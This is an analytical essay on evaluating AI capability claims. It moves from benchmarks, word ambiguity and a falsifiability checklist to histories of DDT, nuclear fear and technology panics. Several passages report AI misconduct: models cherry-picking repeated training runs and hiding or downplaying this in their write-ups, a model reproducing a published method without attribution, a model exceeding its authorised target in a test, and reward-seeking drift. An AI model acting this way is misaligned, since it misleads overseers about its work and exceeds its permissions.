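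ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also improved with an adapter, scoring 97.5 percent compared with 49.8 percent on the standard harness.

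The Next Web's headline still overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, which gives models very little help, the best score rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months. Scores also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. With that harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent at a medium reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The maximum setting cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

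Both scores are valid. The standard one is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The adapted one is closer to what a customer could get out of the product, and to how a person plays, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A good harness can also raise the score of a much cheaper model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a freely available model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56 percent on a contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many small design choices rather than one trick. The contest has its own rules and limits, so this score is not directly comparable with Astra's.

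A perfect score in small turn-based games is a poor basis for announcing AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Marcus expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended work, and other evidence supports him. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular tasks of Epoch AI's researchers, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks. After newer models came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

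Hong, Burnham and Bye think benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is because designers choose tasks that are easy to mark and companies sometimes train their models for the test. Many benchmarks also compare new models with old ones rather than with people.

Jack Clark was more confident in his newsletter, Import AI. *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, as "a reliable proxy" for general coding competence. Clark supports this by saying that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI. That is better evidence than the score because it concerns real work, but it covers the people most likely to have adopted the tools early.

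### Words with a technical and an everyday sense

Some claims about AI are hard to refute because a key word has two meanings, which linguists call *polysemy*. Polysemy is normally harmless, but in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from it. A company uses a familiar word, the public hears the familiar meaning, and if anyone objects, the company can fall back on a narrow definition. The three call this *glosslighting*, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

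| Word | Everyday sense | Technical sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Seeing or hearing something that isn't there | False or invented output |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Writing intermediate steps before the answer |
| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting facts about oneself that another model could not work out |
| Alignment | Sharing human values | Doing well on chosen stand-ins, such as people's ratings of answers |
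| Agent | Someone who acts on their own intentions | A program that turns inputs into actions, often in a loop |

A well-known paper on *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means getting a model to write out its steps, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the technique "elicits reasoning". This can mislead without any intent to deceive, because researchers, investors and journalists will read the title differently. The field's name has a similar history, since John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop.

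The argument goes wrong when it treats the technical sense as a complete description. LaCroix and his co-authors say that an "agentic" system is simply a loop that generates text, calls other software and repeats. Like "only predicts the next word", this is accurate but incomplete, because how much a loop can achieve depends on what happens inside it. OpenAI's models were running in loops of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face.

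Skeptics can also use a word's double meaning. "Understanding" may mean the ability to explain an idea and apply it to new cases, which a test can measure, or an inner experience of grasping it, which no current test can measure. If a skeptic says that AI can't understand physics, then switches to the second meaning once a model passes a physics test, the claim becomes impossible to refute.

A claim that a model is "aligned" can be checked by replacing the word with its technical definition and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model". Part of the evidence is a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra's result is impressive and a good reason to prefer it to Sol, but staying within its limits in one test is a much weaker reason to trust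 it with anything important than sharing our values would be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, "seems pretty misaligned to me" (Mowshowitz, 2026). He meant that it drifts from what users want towards whatever an automated grader will reward. A model could do that and still pass OpenAI's test.

### Missed dates

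Boosters have a long record of predicting capabilities too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. Tesla began offering rides in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. In 2022 it closed the venture that was building its self-driving system.

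In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital systems, employed 55 percent more radiologists than when he spoke. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

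All three forecasts failed, though they deserve some credit for being specific enough to check. They were mostly wrong about how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into a system that hospitals or cities will rely on. Their failure did not show that the technology would never come. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so a skeptic who concluded from Musk's missed deadline that they were impossible was also wrong.

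### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Forecasts that AI will soon improve itself depend on whether it can do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

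On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the one with the best score. Suppose a useless method produces scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, which will look like an improvement. The models' notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them.

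Two newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique without attribution.

This is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2026 models could replace AI researchers, but it covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and points out that most research benchmarks cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring anything broader is getting harder as the models improve.

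### Stating a claim so that it can fail

A claim about ability is checkable if it specifies a task, a setup, a baseline and a date.

| Part | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system must do, and how someone will score it | Hinton's remark about reading scans became a forecast about a profession |
| Setup | Tools, memory, settings, budget and number of attempts | Astra's score could be 38.6, 62.7 or 99.9 percent |
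| Baseline | The person, model or method to compare it with | Sol's method would have counted as a success |
| Date | When the test took place, or the deadline for a forecast | People could still quote March's scores of under 1 percent in September |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a good example of how to check a capability claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave all participants the same task, making a training script run faster, and eight hours of active work to do it. It randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, because better researchers might otherwise have chosen the newer model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

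Yet Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method in Epoch's test. A booster could accurately cite METR's result and a skeptic Epoch's, because the tasks were different. METR asked people to improve a number they could measure at every step, while Epoch asked the model to come up with a new idea by itself.

"AI will soon automate AI research" has none of the four parts. A falsifiable version might be "By July 2027, a model will achieve at least half the gain of a human technique published after the model's training data ends, working alone for 3,000 GPU-hours without internet access." The technique must be published after the training data ends because a model could otherwise score well by remembering the answer. A skeptic can replace "a model will" with "no model will", so that both sides can bet on the same result.

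### Why an error about ability does not settle the risk

Suppose a safety advocate thinks there is an 80 percent chance that by 2035 someone will build an AI system able to overpower human institutions. She puts the chance that such a system would try at 20 percent, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it at 50 percent. Her estimate of the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8 percent.

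If a skeptic convinces her that progress is slower than she thought and she halves the 80 percent to 40, her estimate of disaster falls to 4 percent, which is still far too high to ignore. If fast progress instead makes her certain that somebody will build the system, the estimate rises only to 10 percent. Most of the disagreement between her and someone who puts the risk at a hundredth of a percent must therefore be about how such a system would behave and how well people could control it. Test scores in mathematics or puzzle games are hardly evidence about either. OpenAI's test of whether its models stay within their authorised targets is more relevant, though it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

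Many harms also require much less than general intelligence. Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network without being able to do an ordinary office job, and biased hiring software can harm applicants without being intelligent. For these risks, the useful question is how well a system performs the particular task.

A model's weaknesses can also be dangerous. A company that relied on a model to test its own safeguards would be in trouble if the model searched for lucky runs and left them out of its report, as Sol did. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, which he calls a "nightmare combination" when AI is starting to automate AI research. Marcus doubts that Astra is close to AGI but worries that it appears harder to monitor than earlier systems. Because outsiders don't know how it works, he is less confident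 about both what it can do and what new risks it brings.

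## Pesticides, nuclear power and nanotechnology: critics described as irrational

Nobody can yet say whether the people Sacks accuses of panic about AI are right. Defenders of pesticides and nuclear power also called their critics hysterical or phobic, but those technologies have been around long enough for researchers to measure much of what the two sides disputed.

### Rachel Carson and DDT

DDT, the first of the modern synthetic insecticides, protected soldiers and civilians from typhus and malaria during the Second World War. By the mid-1960s Americans were spending more than a billion dollars a year on pesticides. The US Department of Agriculture was responsible for both promoting farming and regulating pesticides. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019), the department's local agents joined the chemical companies' salesmen in urging farmers to rely almost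 entirely on spraying.

Rachel Carson had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service for 16 years as a biologist and writer, and her books about the sea were bestsellers. In *Silent Spring* (1962), she argued that DDT builds up in animals and returns to people in their food, because it lasts for years and dissolves much more readily in fat than in water. If somebody later proved that it harmed human health, she warned, it might be too late to act. She called for tests of whether pesticides cause cancer, genetic damage or birth defects. She did not ask for a ban, and wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

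*The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist*, published by the Environment & Society Portal, collects examples of critics who responded to Carson with remarks about her character and personal life. *Time* magazine's reviewer called her case "hysterically overemphatic" and attributed it to a "mystical attachment to the balance of nature". Ezra Taft Benson, a former agriculture secretary, told former President Eisenhower in a private letter that she was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster" was so worried about genetics. Edwin Diamond, who had briefly worked with her, wrote that her book stirred up readers' "latent demons of paranoia", as the historian David Hecht recounts in *How to make a villain*. Others dismissed her as an amateur because no university or laboratory employed her. None of these remarks could help a reader decide whether DDT was killing birds.

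The pesticide makers' trade association spent $25,000, a large sum at the time, on a publicity campaign, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*. Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid was the industry's most visible spokesman. In April 1963 he told CBS viewers that following Carson would mean a return to "the Dark Ages", a jeopardy claim against a ban she had not proposed.

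White-Stevens also told reporters that the misuse of pesticides had killed 89 people in 1961 and that aspirin had killed 128, as the historian Michelle Mart (2010) recounts in *Rhetoric and Response*. Even if the figures were correct, they counted accidental poisonings, while Carson worried mainly about small doses over many years. More relevantly, he said that an annual count by volunteer birdwatchers showed robin numbers rising by nearly 1,200 percent in two decades. Scientists quickly refuted this argument when it finally appeared in a scientific journal in 1964.

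Calling a critic hysterical shifts attention from the hazard to the critic. Even Carson's supporters spent much of their time describing her character, which was no more informative about DDT than her opponents' descriptions of her. Mart found that favourable articles called her "a realist" and a "trained biologist", and one described her as "a gentle little woman".

Carson also described her opponents as irrational. She accused pest control agencies of "fanatic zeal" and said weedkillers gave their users a "giddy sense of power". But she put these remarks beside long accounts of dead fish and birds, so a reader who disliked her tone could still check her cases.

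### What Kennedy's advisers found

The bacteriologist I. L. Baldwin wrote the most respectable reply, in the journal *Science*. He conceded that pesticides could be hazardous and that people had sometimes been careless with them, but wrote that most scientists in the field "feel that the danger of damage is slight". He recommended the reports of two National Academy of Sciences committees for a careful review of the evidence. Baldwin chaired one, and the other was the committee of William Darby, whose own review of the book was titled "Silence, Miss Carson".

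Several committee members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture or to manufacturers, and everything in a report needed unanimous approval. Baldwin's committee gave two pages to the wildlife that farm spraying killed. A reader who counted Baldwin, Darby and the Academy as three independent authorities would have been relying on one small group.

Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, read extracts from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in *The New Yorker* in June 1962 and handed out copies at the committee's next meeting. President Kennedy also expressed concern, and his science adviser set up a panel, which heard from both sides over eight months. Department of Agriculture officials treated pesticide use as all or nothing and refused to discuss the merits of particular products. Company scientists emphasised safety and the high cost of developing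 new chemicals. Carson answered questions for most of a day, and members found her much more moderate than the dramatic passages of her book had led them to expect.

In *Use of Pesticides* (1963), the President's Science Advisory Committee confirmed much of what Rachel Carson had said about wildlife. In some heavily sprayed areas, nearly 80 percent of birds had died. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of a chemical closely related to DDT. Plankton contained 5 parts per million, or 250 times as much, and the fat of fish that ate the plankton contained hundreds or thousands. Grebes that ate the fish died. Americans with no special exposure had an average of 12 parts per million of DDT in their own fat.

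The panel also found that the government had weaker evidence on the products' safety than on whether they killed pests. Regulators had set legal limits for residues of four chemicals, including dieldrin, although nobody had found a dose that left test animals unharmed. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the manufacturer could still sell it by demanding registration "under protest", and the label did not have to mention the refusal.

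Carson's critics were right on some points, and they could have made those points without mentioning her nerves. The panel wrote that farmers and health officials had to keep using pesticides and that DDT was not very poisonous to people. Volunteers who had swallowed up to 35 milligrams a day showed no apparent ill effects over 18 months. But the panel thought such small studies could not predict the effects of decades of exposure. It recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides, starting with limits on wide-scale use except to control disease-carrying insects.

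Newspapers treated the findings as a vindication, but the government was slower to act. While the panel was still meeting, the Department of Agriculture sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with dieldrin despite the panel's vigorous objections. Restricting commercial use of DDT took almost another decade of lawsuits and campaigning. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), the agency cancelled nearly all remaining uses in June 1972 after three years of inquiries. American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant to DDT, as Carson had warned they would.

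DDT in human fat fell from nearly 8 parts per million in 1971 to 5.9 in 1973, according to the EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975). The Environmental Defense Fund, whose founders brought the original lawsuit over DDT, celebrated the recovery of the bald eagle in *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*. In 1963, the lower 48 states had fewer than 500 known pairs of bald eagles.

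### Did she cause millions of malaria deaths?

Four decades after *Silent Spring*, new critics accused Carson of mass killing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, claimed on a website it set up that millions suffer from malaria because "one person sounded a false alarm". A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. In 2007 Senator Tom Coburn objected to naming a post office after Carson.

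Unlike "spinster", this charge concerns consequences, so historians and doctors can check it. It has several problems:

- The 1972 ban applied only in the United States. It exempted public health uses, and American companies could still export DDT.
- Mosquitoes had begun to resist DDT in Greece by 1951, 11 years before the book, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*. Heavy use on farms helped to cause this.
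- The worldwide eradication programme that relied on DDT had excluded sub-Saharan Africa from the start. *Malaria eradication in Mexico* puts the share of the world's cases and deaths in the excluded territories at 90 percent.
- Health officials already considered that programme a failure by 1969, as *The Global Health System* recounts, because donors had tired of paying, mosquitoes had become resistant and some communities had objected to the spraying.

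The broadest evidence comes from *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), which searched the medical literature for places where malaria had fallen and then returned. It found 75 cases in 61 countries. Writers at the time blamed a weakened control programme in 91 percent of them, most often one that had run out of money, and resistance to insecticides or drugs in 32 percent. By the paper's dates, 26 of the 75 resurgences began before 1972.

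In India, DDT paid for by American aid helped cut malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the aid ended, India could not make or buy enough insecticide, and its supply fell more than 30 percent short in 1965–66. By 1976 cases had risen to 6 million. The shortage came from a budget decision made seven years before the American ban on DDT. Cohen and colleagues caution that only 16 percent of the causes in their review rested on detailed analysis. The rest were assertions, so the review's percentages are rough.

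A narrower complaint about DDT's stigma is more plausible. South Africa's Ministry of Health (2006) reported that malaria cases fell from 64,868 in 2000 to 7,754 in 2005, "mainly because" the country had resumed spraying DDT inside houses. The World Health Organization endorsed the method in 2006. Tren and Roberts (2011), in *DDT Paradox*, complained that activists were still campaigning for a worldwide ban and that officials were promoting an arbitrary 2020 deadline for ending production. If health ministries or donors avoided a useful tool because of its reputation, some people probably died as a result. Estimating how many would require comparing places where donors refused to pay for DDT with similar places where they did not.

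An assessment of DDT spraying would also have to count any harm from the spraying itself. *The Pine River Statement*, a 2009 review, found growing evidence that exposure to DDT may be linked to breast cancer, diabetes and slower development in children. That evidence was much less certain than the evidence that malaria kills.

Neither argument depends on making Carson a villain. She died in 1964 and had written mainly about farms, forests and suburbs. Hecht argues that critics who portray her as a villain are trying to avoid a debate, because their readers then have no reason to consider the milder criticisms. He and other historians add that these critics' real target was government regulation in general. This also attacks the critics' motives, but it explains their error after others have shown that they were wrong, which is the order C. S. Lewis recommended.

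### A psychiatrist diagnoses the opponents of nuclear power

The American psychiatrist Robert DuPont, who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, became interested in nuclear power around 1980. In Frontline's *Dr. Robert DuPont*, a public television interview, he said a journalist had asked him to watch 11 years of network news coverage of the subject. He watched 13 hours of it and concluded that it was "basically a 'what if' story" about accidents that might happen. He said people fear nuclear power more than cars or cigarettes for four reasons: an accident would do its damage all at once, somebody else controls the risk, the technology is unfamiliar, and most people think they can do without it.

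*Nuclear fear a phobia* (November 1984), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported that the US Energy Department had agreed to pay DuPont $85,000 to find out whether people could overcome their fear of nuclear power. DuPont called the fear "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited by the political opposition". In the later interview he said he had no stake in nuclear power. Viewers might reasonably have wanted to know about the grant, since he was asking them to trust his judgement. But he had held his view for years before the department paid him.

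DuPont's diagnosis of phobia is weak because it assumes that he is right about the safety of nuclear reactors. He treats people who are afraid of lifts by getting them to ride in lifts until the fear fades, and he says that facts have very little to do with it. This is good treatment because lifts really are safe, as the patient usually knows. Opponents of nuclear power disagree with him about whether reactors are safe.

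DuPont's proposed cures had the same flaw. He wanted to bring schoolchildren into power stations, train frightened adults as airlines train nervous flyers, and build reactors in the middle of big cities so that people would see them every day. Familiarity reduces fear whether or not the thing is dangerous, as his own examples show. He complained that 55 million Americans had lost their fear of cigarettes, and that nuclear power station workers were so relaxed that managers had to threaten to fire them to make them follow safety routines.

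DuPont did have one argument about the hazard itself, the industry's good safety record. But a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 20 years without a severe release of radiation. The chance of such a record is 82 percent if the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and 98 percent if it is 1 in 100,000. Twenty good years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2. To learn more, engineers have to study how a reactor might fail, which means taking "what if" stories seriously.

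### Testing the diagnosis

Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested whether opposition to nuclear power came from anxiety. Their questionnaire about the Diablo Canyon power station in California asked 210 students about nuclear power, the environment and their own anxieties. Attitudes to nuclear power had no significant relationship with anxiety about ageing, dependency or death, and students who had protested against nuclear power were less anxious than the others about depending on people. Students who accepted nuclear power were more likely to believe the experts who said it was safe, and less likely to be environmentalists.

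The study sampled only students, who rated their own anxiety. It also does not fully refute DuPont, since a person can be terrified of flying and calm about everything else. But it is good evidence against the idea that opponents were anxious people looking for something to fear. An article from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Risks and psychic costs of alternative energy sources for generating electricity*, had suggested a similar idea. It used the reaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to illustrate how constantly anxious people may come to care more about the thing they fear than about loss of life.

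In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe, but DuPont did not change his diagnosis. Years later, in the Frontline interview, he said that Europe's continuing concern about Chernobyl made no sense "from a radiation point of view". He may have been right about most of the continent, where doses were low, but he gave no figures. He also said that a nuclear power station could not explode, which is true of a nuclear explosion but not of the kind that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor. His diagnosis fails the reversal question because it was the same before and after a real disaster.

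He had a stronger case in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima power station in Japan, because Americans' fear was plainly too large for the hazard. He told NPR, in *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011), that Americans were reacting out of all proportion and that people in California were taking potassium iodide. The drug protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, which was not a realistic danger on the other side of the Pacific. At that point the earthquake and tsunami had killed thousands of people, and the radiation had killed no one.

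He was also partly right about journalists. David Rubin, who chaired a government task force on the coverage of Three Mile Island, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that reporters "knew shockingly little about nuclear power" and focused too much on the worst case. But Rubin also put much of the blame on confused officials and utility managers, whom the psychiatric explanation did not cover.

The diagnosis does not seem to have persuaded the public. DuPont thought the opponents had won, because fear had led to safety requirements that made reactors unaffordable. The diagnosis did lead the Energy Department to pay for a study of the fear. DuPont's work treated public concern as something for a psychiatrist to reduce, and it could not establish whether any of that concern was justified.

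### Psychiatrists against the bomb

Other psychiatrists diagnosed the supporters of nuclear weapons. From the 1960s to the 1980s, activists in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union developed what the historian Paula Michaels calls "nuclear psychiatry" in *'Wars Begin in the Minds of Men'* (2022). They argued that avoidance, denial and dehumanisation of the enemy made the arms race possible, and hoped to help end it by explaining this to leaders and the public. They also studied how the threat of war affected children and adolescents.

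The research on children was ordinary psychology, and other researchers could repeat it. The diagnosis of denial had the same defect as DuPont's. A general who believes that nuclear weapons prevent war is predicting how governments behave, and to show that he is wrong, a critic needs evidence from the record of crises, near misses and agreements. The psychiatrists may have been right that some officials avoided thinking about what the weapons would do. But an official with a careful theory of deterrence could make the same decision as one in denial, and only an argument about deterrence would answer both.

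### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Some of the European concern that DuPont dismissed was well founded. In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and in June the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, based on what they knew of clay soils, which bind caesium. But plants continue to absorb caesium from the acid, peaty soils of the hills, so the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

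The British sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers in the years after the accident. Officials had advised them to keep their sheep in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year. Scientists also spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce contamination in sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

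Without needing to call the farmers phobic, officials did not assess what they said about grass, soil and sheep, because they assumed that only knowledge about radiation mattered. The farmers had money at stake, but that had no bearing on whether sheep thrive behind a fence. In this case the officials were overconfident, and their broken promise of three weeks gave the farmers good reason to doubt what officials said next.

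### Nanotechnologists who feared the public

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. In the early 2000s many people in the field expected the public to turn against it, as Europeans had turned against genetically modified food. Arie Rip, who studies science and technology at the University of Twente, examined this expectation in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). A folk theory, in his sense, is a generalisation that people in a field act on without testing it as they would a scientific theory.

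The physicist Richard Jones summarises three of these theories in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. The first is that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and later says "yuck". Rip thinks this misrepresents the history of GM crops and wrongly treats the public as fickle. The second is the "hype cycle", in which inflated expectations lead to disappointment and then to steady usefulness. Rip considers this a plausible story that people have mistaken for a research finding. The third is that the public is frightened of nanotechnology. Insiders were so sure of this that many expected a film of *Prey*, another Michael Crichton thriller, to cause a major backlash. Surveys had found much less fear than they imagined, and Rip called their attitude "nanophobia-phobia".

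Nanotechnologists expected irrational panic before most of their critics had said anything, so someone who asked whether tiny particles damage the lungs could look like the first sign of it. An agency that expects panic may also spend money on reassurance instead of on testing the particles. It is hard to tell how often this happened, and the worry may have done some good if it led developers to consult people earlier than GM companies had. The prediction of panic is also difficult to disprove, because believers can credit their own precautions when no backlash arrives.

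Rip's joke is also a diagnosis of other people's fears, but it is fairer than most because it is based on a comparison between what insiders expected the public to feel and what surveys measured. DuPont was right that fear should fit "the facts of the risk". Checking whether it does requires measuring both the fear and the risk, and he usually supplied only the first measurement. Huang supplied neither when he predicted that AI warnings will scare graduates away from software.

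### Why the attacks on Carson failed

Carson had advantages that few critics have. She was already famous, and her agent, Marie Rodell, expected opponents to call her a "crackpot and subversive", so Rodell sent advance copies to scientists and other respected people. Most press coverage was favourable. Mart adds that readers already knew about the subject, because government spraying campaigns had killed fish and birds in 1957 and 1958, and a weedkiller that caused cancer in animals had turned up on cranberries just before Thanksgiving in 1959. People who had found dead robins on their own lawns had a reason to believe Carson that did not depend on her temperament.

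The attacks also gave her publicity. Between 10 and 15 million people watched the CBS programme. A biographer judged that White-Stevens seemed abrasive in it and Carson calm, but nobody surveyed viewers before and after.

The advisory panel probably mattered most, because its members could question both sides and did not depend on the Department of Agriculture. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* concludes that without *Silent Spring* the government would probably have kept relying on the committees of Baldwin and Darby. The Cumbrian farmers had no such panel, so judging their advice fell to the same officials who ignored it.

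Carson is also unusual because people remember her. Critics silenced by ridicule did not write famous books, so histories of successful warnings make ridicule look weaker than it is. Organic gardeners and advocates of natural food may have been such critics in the pesticide dispute. They had been making some of the same complaints as Carson for years, and one newspaper said of them, "They may have preached and screamed, but their voices were small." Darby tried to discredit Carson by grouping her with "pseudo-scientists and faddists". Another newspaper praised her for not quoting organic organisations.

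Mart thinks that Carson deliberately kept her distance from them. *Silent Spring* ends by recommending laboratory alternatives, such as sterilising insects, and does not discuss organic farming. Reviewers took the reassuring message that only the misuse of pesticides was a problem. Fear of being called a crank may thus have shaped the most successful warning of its time, although a bolder book might have had no influence. The United States banned DDT, but by 1994 its farmers were using twice as much pesticide as in 1962.

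## How often past warnings proved right

Rachel Carson was largely right about pesticides and wildlife, but some of the people who called the fear of nuclear power excessive also had a point. A speaker can therefore cite whichever case suits a conclusion about AI. Boosters often argue more generally that people have always feared new technology and have always been wrong, and that today's fears about AI are therefore wrong as well. Assessing this argument requires knowing how often past warnings proved right and how much that should affect a decision.

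### Radio addicts and comic books

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) has the best material for this argument. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, comparing them to alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictions on them. Teenage aggression continued, and critics later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

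Similar complaints go back much further. Eighteenth-century writers worried about a mania for reading novels, and *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* quotes Socrates' warning that writing would make learners forgetful. *Social media and moral panics* lists cheap Victorian crime stories, pinball machines and violent videos as other targets of complaint.

Orben, a psychologist, describes a four-stage cycle. People begin to worry about what a new technology is doing to the young. Politicians take up the worry and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it.

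This history is a good reason to doubt claims that a new medium will ruin a generation, especially if the same words would have fitted the radio. It is a weaker reason to think the old worries were false. In Orben's account, evidence rarely settled them, and people found something else to worry about. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* also finds that people who have used a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, so a worry can fade without anyone disproving it.

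*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research showing that technologies from early portable cameras to drones went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way. They may, but that wouldn't show the concerns were mistaken. Cameras did make it easier to photograph strangers, and people got used to the loss of privacy.

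Most lists of technology panics cover media and entertainment, and the people who compile them choose fears that now look funny. They leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, which were also new once. Orben thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be quick enough to catch it. She is also wary of the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments should act against a suspected hazard before there is proof of harm, because it can block useful technology and tends to ignore benefits. She prefers early, provisional rules that regulators monitor and correct.

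### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested the claim that precaution produces many false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. Nearly a third of these appear in one list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. It says that in some cases those who raised the alarm "knew or should have known this all along", which is an attack on their motives.

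The researchers checked each case against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against journal articles where no such review existed. They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. The table gives results from Hansen and Tickner's 2013 update in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

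| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists, and people or nature are exposed to it | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
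| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted on a risk that was not there | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return. The disease did return, but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.
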